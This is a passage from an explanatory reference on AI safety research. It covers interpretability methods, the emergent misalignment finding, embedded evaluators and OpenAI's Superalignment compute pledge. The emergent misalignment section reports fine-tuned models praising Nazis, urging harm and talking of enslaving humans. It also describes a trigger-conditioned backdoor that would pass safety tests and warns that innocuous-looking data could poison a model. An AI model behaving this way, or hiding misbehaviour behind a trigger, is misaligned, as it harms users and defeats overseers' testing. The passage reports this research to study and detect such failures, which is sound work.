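### Cheap tests of an expensive method

The most damaging criticism of sparse autoencoders came from comparisons with much simpler tools, such as linear probes. A linear probe is a single direction that a researcher fits to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Once the model has processed the examples, a laptop can fit the probe in minutes.

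In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The gap was clearest on kinds of prompts missing from the training examples, where the team had hoped that features representing real concepts would help. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team, which had built Gemma Scope, deprioritized basic research on the method and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

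Academics had reached similar conclusions a few weeks earlier. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tested in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) whether the features helped to classify text when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Across 113 datasets the features sometimes beat ordinary methods, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods brought no consistent gain. At Stanford, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues built a test called AxBench (2025), in which simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour; the best way to steer the model was to ask it in a prompt.

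Both university groups relied on Gemma Scope, so they could test autoencoders that would have taken them 140,000 GPU-hours to train. They needed only enough compute to run models of up to 9 billion parameters. Much of the evidence against the method therefore also depended on Google's large budget. Outsiders could not have run the same tests on Claude or GPT-4.

Templeton's team had a partial answer to this kind of result, which is that an autoencoder can reveal something unexpected, while a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. In one experiment on deception, they found a feature for internal conflict that they say they might not have predicted. They also made directions from the same few examples they used to pick out features, and most of those directions failed to steer Claude, but probes usually work much better with more examples. The argument for sparse autoencoders is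 therefore strongest when nobody knows what to look for, which is also the hardest case to test.

Another objection concerns the automatic scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), by Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol, compares trained transformers with ones whose parameters are random. The autoencoders' quality scores were broadly similar for both. A random network has learned nothing, but it still turns each word into a distinctive pattern of activity, so an autoencoder can find "features" that only reflect the text. A high score is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. This problem affects the steering results less, because a random network has no sensible behaviour to steer.

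*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) places this among similar failures of other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain responses because they had not corrected for running many statistical tests. As a remedy, the paper proposes testing every explanation against a rival one, with a stated margin of uncertainty. This takes little compute, although comparing with a random network means doing much of the analysis twice.

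Researchers still use and develop sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, featured a second Gemma Scope in January 2026, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new variant that researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were developing in June. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work that applies the method to tasks far from its original use, such as filtering training data and building search tools.

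### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups questioned the original reason for training autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's computations as sparsely with its own neurons as with autoencoder features. The neurons are already part of the model, so this analysis doesn't require training an autoencoder.

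The broadest attack came in October from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had worked with Chris Olah on some of the early evidence for superposition, including a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and now argues that they misread that evidence. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer had seemed understandable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

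Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4%. These percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. Many apparent oddities seem to come from neurons developing gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

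A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. It studied a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though comparing against random text makes the task easier.

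inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, responded within three weeks with tests on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person can't read through that many, even if each has a clear meaning. In two other models built from experts, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the way the model sorted tokens before the neurons received them. The post did not test Cammarata's 90% figure.

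Anthropic published its own evidence in a pair of posts on 23 November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it added the name "John" both times.

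In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness that probes had already exposed in sparse autoencoders.

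Working with neurons also costs money. One published method describes neurons for about 4.6 cents each, so describing all 458,752 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would cost about $21,000. Many research grants could cover that, and if one group publishes its results, other groups don't have to pay for them again.

### Did large budgets steer the field?

*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by Sara Hooker, then at Google, describes how equipment shapes research in general. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Ideas that suit no existing chip may look like failures. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the key ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at the huge numbers of parallel multiplications involved. Graphics chips, designed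 for video games, later handled them well. Hooker notes that a 2012 project used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats, and that a year later another team did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

Sparse autoencoders seem to have benefited from suiting the available hardware. Bricken and colleagues tried several older forms of dictionary learning before choosing the autoencoder, partly because it could handle very large datasets. An autoencoder is mostly two large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well, while the older methods often solve a separate optimization problem for every activation. The team also chose it because they worried that stronger methods might find features that the model itself could not access.

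It is harder to show that large budgets determined which question researchers studied. The best evidence is a remark in the same paper that much of interpretability would now depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", at which frontier laboratories excel. A company with thousands of GPUs has an obvious interest in such problems. A sparse autoencoder's loss also falls predictably as compute rises, which makes a bigger run easy to justify. Templeton's team admitted that they could study very scientifically how to lower this loss without knowing whether it measured what they cared about.

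But the order of events doesn't fit a simple version of the story. A start-up working with artificial data chose the method, and a group with donated GPUs made it work on Pythia, before any company spent heavily on it. Universities also took it up eagerly, because small autoencoders take little compute to train. Neurons also looked like a poor alternative in 2023. According to Cammarata, the typical neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference since then to better tools and newer models.

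Those early scores also support the main defence of the large runs, that only scale could show whether the method worked on real models. Results from a one-layer network helped persuade researchers that neurons were unreadable, which may not be true of modern models. Sparse autoencoders could also have failed to carry over to larger models, and work on Pythia-70M would not have revealed it. The 2024 runs on Claude and GPT-4 showed that they did carry over.

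This defence is stronger for the first large run than for the later ones. By the summer of 2024 it was clear that the method could find features in production models, but it was unclear whether those features were more useful than a probe. Researchers could have started testing this on a laptop in 2023, using Cunningham's autoencoders. The best-known comparisons appeared only in early 2025, after three companies had trained autoencoders with millions of features.

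## Emergent misalignment: a finding made through paid access to a company's model

Outsiders could not look inside Claude or GPT-4, but by 2024 OpenAI was selling a limited way to change some of its models. A customer uploads examples, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on its own machines, and the customer can question the altered version online. In February 2025 a small group of researchers reported that GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous advice after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. They called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

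### Forty out of a hundred

Owain Evans left Oxford in 2022 to start Truthful AI, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), his team was studying how well language models can describe themselves. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, such as choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The examples never used words like "risk", but a model trained on them described its own decisions as bold and risk-seeking.

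Next the team fine-tuned the model on code with security holes. When asked to rate the security of its code out of 100, the model answered 15, which was about right. It gave its own alignment a 40. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, mentioned this to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology. She suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The team then asked it harmless questions, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored, and it talked about enslaving humans and recommended taking expired medication. If they had stopped after the refusal, they might have decided that the model was fine.

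Betley told Quanta Magazine that it was "like a totally accidental finding", and he, Tan and colleagues called it "a coincidental discovery" in conference slides titled *Emergent Misalignment*. But the discovery was only partly accidental. The team wanted to know whether a model can tell when it is misaligned, so they had a reason to ask the question that revealed the misalignment, though they hadn't expected the low score to be accurate. Lewis Thomas had put off his puzzle about rabbits' ears partly because he could not afford more rabbits, but Betley's team could follow theirs up by paying for a few more questions.

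The slides list eight authors, one of them an independent researcher and the rest at Truthful AI, University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Warsaw University of Technology, the University of Toronto, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of California, Berkeley. None worked for OpenAI. It is unclear who paid for the fine-tuning. OpenAI sometimes gives researchers free credits, as it did for Cunningham's team, and may have done so here.

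The experiments probably cost little. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024, it charged $25 per million training tokens. The team used 6,000 examples. If each was about 300 tokens long, one pass through them used 1.8 million tokens and cost $45. A hundred such runs, to allow for repeats and comparisons, would have cost $4,500, plus a fee for generating the models' answers.

### The experiment and its controls

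In each training example, someone who seems new to programming asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. After training on these examples, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is probably the better guide, since the questions in the first set were selected.

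At a rate of 5.9%, the effect is easy to miss. A researcher who reads four answers has about a one-in-five chance of seeing a bad one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 50 answers.

Evans (2025), in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, described three comparisons that narrow down the cause:

- With the same requests but secure code in the replies, the model showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code is harmless in itself.
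- When the users asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as teaching, there was essentially no misalignment.
- A jailbroken model, fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, behaved quite differently. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but was far more likely to give a malicious answer to a harmless question.

The teaching comparison is the most informative because the assistant's replies were identical to those in the main experiment, and only the apparent intention behind them had changed. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* quotes Evans's conclusion that "intention matters, not just the code".

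Evans's tentative explanation is that each training step makes the model a little more malicious, because a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to slip a security flaw into a beginner's program. The model could in principle learn to be malicious only when it writes code, but none of the examples trains it to stay well behaved elsewhere. Evans also found that models gave more misaligned answers when a question was formatted like the coding examples, so they had partly learned to limit the behavior to coding contexts.

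Training on number sequences that included 666 and 911, instead of code, also produced the effect, at least when the questions resembled the training data in format. Open models gave misaligned answers too, so the effect was not limited to OpenAI's models. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote insecure code and gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a trigger, so it would have passed a safety test that left the trigger out.

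Emergent misalignment seemed to depend on model size. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it more weakly than GPT-4o, and the newer GPT-4.1 showed it more strongly. GPT-4o mini showed it only when the team asked for answers in code. A group that could use only small models might therefore have run the same experiment and seen no effect.

### Twenty minutes on one GPU

Once researchers knew what to look for, they could study the effect without GPT-4o. In June 2025 Turner and colleagues, including researchers at Imperial College London, reported stronger effects from training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. A model with 14 billion parameters gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. They also found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

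They also reduced the fine-tuning to almost the smallest change possible. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every number in a model. An adapter leaves those numbers alone and adds a small trainable correction. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, a rank-1 adapter replaces it with

W + baᵀ,

where a and b are single columns of numbers. The correction measures how far the layer's input points along a, and adds that much of b to the output. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training adjusts only 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. One such adapter, on one matrix, was enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

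This training takes very little compute. By the six-operations rule used earlier for autoencoders, training 14 billion parameters on 1.8 million tokens takes 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 20 minutes on an A100 running at 40% of its top speed. The half-billion-parameter model would take less than a minute. Turner's group probably did many more runs to find good settings, but an academic with four GPUs could do the same.

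### What OpenAI could see

That June, OpenAI also published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which reproduced the effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

They then ran experiments that OpenAI's customers could not. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree, so safety training had neither caused the effect nor prevented it. They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that gave higher scores to bad answers. The model became misaligned even though it never saw a malicious reply to copy. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described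 itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o as it processed some of its original training text. They compared the features before and after the bad fine-tuning and took the 1,000 that had risen most. They strengthened each one in the ordinary model to see whether it caused misalignment, and ended up with ten that also suppressed misalignment when weakened in the misaligned models.

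The feature with the strongest effect, named the "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* added that the same fine-tuning weakens features linked to the normal assistant. Restoring one of these features brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested.

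The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the ordinary tests didn't detect misalignment until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* acknowledges that this was a relatively easy case. The researchers already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and had Betley's questions to elicit it. A problem that nobody has reported yet would be harder to find.

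OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, so the cost of training the autoencoder is a guess. If the layer was 10,000 numbers wide, the autoencoder would have had about 42 billion parameters. Training it on 40 billion tokens, as OpenAI did for its earlier GPT-4 autoencoder, would take about 10²² operations, or roughly 22,000 A100 GPU-hours. Even at the hourly price of an H100, that would cost less than $50,000. A grant could have covered this, but researchers outside OpenAI would still have lacked the activations to train on.

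### The finding in 2026

Researchers still accept that the effect is real, but disagree about how common it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (May 2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. It was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the 40% that Turner's group got from a 14-billion-parameter model. The training data may explain some of the difference, since Turner's group was trying to make the effect as strong as possible.

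*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models usually master the task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early avoids most of the misalignment and keeps over 90% of task performance. Evans had seen insecure code and misaligned answers increase together from early in training, which would make early stopping less effective.

In July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. When they repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, realignment seemed fast, but most of that speed disappeared once they controlled for response length. OpenAI had reported that 35 small training steps on correct code almost eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment. Rao's result is a reason to check that claim but does not refute it, because the two groups used different set-ups.

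The cause also remains unsettled. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This fits OpenAI's idea that the fine-tuning draws on something already in the model, but doesn't show that it draws on a persona. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but its explanation as contested. It proposes a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, partly so that researchers can test rival explanations under the same conditions.

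### Access or compute

The three main studies needed very different things. The costs below are the rough estimates given above.

| Study | Access needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o | A fine-tuning service | About $45 per run, on OpenAI's machines |
| Turner and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model | Open weights | About 20 minutes per run on one A100 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Activations, original training text and unreleased models | Perhaps 22,000 A100-hours for the autoencoder |

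Betley's team would have gained little from having its own cluster for its work on GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not let anyone download the model. Customers of a fine-tuning service can choose the training examples, adjust a few settings and ask the resulting model any number of questions, but they can't see the weights, the activations or the original training text. They could therefore discover that GPT-4o had changed, but could not look inside it for the toxic persona.

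Services may also withhold the intermediate versions from a model's training, which customers would need in order to tell when the misalignment began. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends that providers release them. For customers who can't get them, the best remedy it found was a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

The provider can also raise the price, retire a model before others have repeated an experiment on it, or reject training data that it considers harmful. Emergent misalignment gives it a reason to be stricter about training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* warns that an attacker could make a model malicious by uploading data that looks innocuous enough to pass a provider's filters. A filter that caught such data would probably also stop an outsider from repeating Betley's experiment. Open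 weights avoid this dependence on the provider, because nobody can recall them.

This evidence supports the view that access constrains researchers more than compute does, but the example favours that view because fine-tuning takes so little compute. If the effect is consistent only in models above 200 billion parameters, researchers need substantial hardware as well as open weights. At the usual two bytes per parameter, such a model needs at least 400 gigabytes of memory, more than the 320 gigabytes on four 80-gigabyte GPUs. Compressing the model would make it fit but might change its behaviour. Shared services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers inspect large open models remotely, can also help.

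Compute matters even more for questions about pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. OpenAI's explanation implies that a model would be harder to misalign if its pretraining text contained fewer villains. The most direct test is to train two models from scratch, one with the villains' speech removed, and then fine-tune both on bad advice. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model took 33,500 GPU-hours to train, so training two models of that size would take almost two years on an academic's four GPUs, and models that small might not show the effect clearly. Access to GPT-4o would not help, because its pretraining is already finished.

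### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, several AI companies have promised independent evaluators much deeper access than a fine-tuning service provides. These "embedded" evaluators work inside the company with some of its internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late to catch some problems. Its main example, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

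For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company wants public scrutiny of its decisions but says it cannot publish all the relevant information, because some is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators got company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require redactions but, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions.

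*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was able to tell readers about the redactions, but they have to trust its judgement on the points that matter most.

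OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with its own assignment. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

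Other critics were harsher. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assignments were very narrow, that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, accused it of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

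Apollo Research and OpenAI already disagree about the scope of Apollo's assignment. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described six people working inside OpenAI for four months, covering training, testing and internal use of its models. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Apollo has the right to explain publicly how its access was limited, so its final report should make clear what it could and could not examine.

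Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI will pay for the compute during a six-week study of its alignment tests, while Transluce and its staff take no payment. Compute is therefore not the main point of contention. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It can use some of its own tests and ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree.

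These terms suit an inspection better than open-ended research. Betley's team came across emergent misalignment while studying something else, followed it up without asking anyone, and published what they found. A Transluce researcher who noticed something equally odd in one of OpenAI's internal-only models could report it to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but could not publish it under the agreement.

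## OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge and the proposals to fix laboratories' compute shares

Safety researchers at AI companies have model access that outsiders lack, but they still compete with other teams for processors. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other work. People familiar with the team told journalists that it had received far less than 20%.

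### One sentence, three budgets

The pledge specified little beyond a percentage. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, quotes a source who said the team never got a clear rule for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI's compute in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The three readings then give the team these amounts:

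| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in year 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the last reading, a team that got a single unit in its first year would be on schedule, and nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. But that reading makes little sense as a research plan. Shapira noted at the time, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, that OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within the same four years. Most of the compute would therefore have arrived as the deadline approached.

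The words "secured to date" tie the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If its compute had doubled every year after that, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been 10% of the total a year later and 1.25% by July 2027. However, "secured" might have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would have made the promised amount larger.

### Quarterly budgets and flex requests

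About half a dozen people described OpenAI's internal system to Kahn. The company reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could request extra GPUs, known as "flex" compute. Managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's flex requests, although its total budget never came close to 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

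Researchers have to justify a project before they get flex compute, so it is not discretionary compute in the sense used here. But it does matter for chance discoveries. If a model does something odd in the second week of a quarter, nobody could have budgeted for the follow-up. A team with a small budget and no flex compute must then drop another experiment or wait, possibly for months.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. This fits Cyert and March's account of slack, in which a surplus goes to projects that some part of the firm strongly backs. Another source disagreed, telling Kahn that the team had been short of compute from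 the start. If so, the dispute over Altman's firing can't be the main explanation.

A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, supports the earlier date. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it actually received 1 to 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

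The 1 to 2% figure seems to be a share of OpenAI's growing total, whereas the pledge concerned its July 2023 stock. If the pledge meant 5% of that stock a year and OpenAI had since doubled its compute, the team would be due only 2.5% of the new total, so the shortfall could be smaller than a comparison with 20% suggests. But if the 1 to 2% counts GPUs rather than computing power, the real share was lower still, because old chips do less work per hour. Murati's reported answer also doesn't sound as if OpenAI was keeping to a slow schedule.

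The two articles may share some sources, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first. Kahn's sources were anonymous, in some cases because OpenAI's separation agreements let it take back equity from former staff who criticized it. But Leike said under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X that they were grateful for his work and needed to keep increasing their safety efforts. They described an approach based much more on testing models in development than on theoretical methods for future ones. OpenAI has since disputed the researchers' belief that it kept better hardware for profitable work. According to Tech Brew, Altman told The New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent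 projects". None of these replies includes a figure for the compute the team received.

Even the smaller share was large by academic standards. One per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 is $50 million, enough to rent 25 million GPU-hours at $2 each. That is around 700 times the roughly 35,000 GPU-hours a year available to an academic with four GPUs.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

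In December 2023, five months after the pledge, the team published its best-known result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues. People train today's models partly by judging their answers, but they may be unable to judge the answers of a system much more capable than they are. Researchers could not yet study this problem directly, so the team used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the more capable system.

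1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, so that it became a passable but unreliable supervisor.
2. The small model labelled new examples, and got some of them wrong.
3. They fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
4. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct answers, which shows the best it could do.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

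performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (best possible − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the large model's best score is 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that copied its supervisor's mistakes would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers trained it to favour its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels. On the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, GPT-4 typically recovered only about 10%. That task is closer to how companies train assistants, so the method is far from a solution. The analogy is also flawed because a small model's mistakes may differ from a human's.

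The experiment shows what a laboratory's safety team could do with limited compute and good access to trained models. The team fine-tuned models that OpenAI had already trained at many sizes, so it did not need compute for pretraining. The same people also worked on the 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, which OpenAI published after the team had disbanded. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked more ambitious ideas, but the article doesn't describe them. Without a record of the refused requests, it is impossible to tell how many discoveries the refusals delayed or whether other laboratories later made them.

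### Where discretionary compute sits in a laboratory

A team that is refused flex compute is competing partly with customers but mainly with other research. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. In March 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extended the evidence beyond OpenAI to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

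Denain and Wu took total spending from the companies' documents but had to estimate the cost of final runs. They divided the number of operations used to train each released model by the number a GPU performs in an hour, then multiplied the resulting GPU-hours by a rental price. A run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, working at 25% of that peak, takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. But if chips work at 15 to 35% of their peak and prices range from $1.50 to $3, the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million, so the shares below are approximate.

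| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs | Left for other research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model and falls to about 12% without the company's video models. Denain and Wu also caution that the shares measure spending, not work done. Experiments use GPUs less efficiently than final runs do, because researchers wait between runs, debug code and lose time to failed jobs.

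Most of a laboratory's discretionary compute is probably in the last column. A final training run has a fixed plan, so researchers can't borrow a tenth of its GPUs for an afternoon to test an idea. Experiments are smaller and easier to rearrange. But the column also includes compute for generating synthetic data and for training models that the company never releases, and managers may plan that work as closely as a final run. The column is therefore best read as an upper limit on the compute that researchers could direct themselves.

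Safety research seems to get a small part of AI laboratories' compute. A paper by the economist Li Gan, described below, cites Anthropic's disclosure that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

### Publishing the split

The Superalignment dispute lasted for years partly because outsiders had no figures to check. Dean and Larsen, whose definition of idle compute appears at the start of this reference, proposed a remedy in November 2026. It has four steps:

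1. The company logs every job with its GPU-hours, its owner, the type of chip and the code or data it used.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into categories with a mixture of AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

Their made-up example for a company under no restrictions looks like this:

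| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |

The proposal aims to slow AI development in a way outsiders can check, rather than to fund safety teams. In a second example, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute (counting customer use that feeds into training) to 20%. Customers receive 51%, so they get roughly two thirds of the compute that the slowdown frees. Safety research would benefit only if someone also set a minimum share for it.

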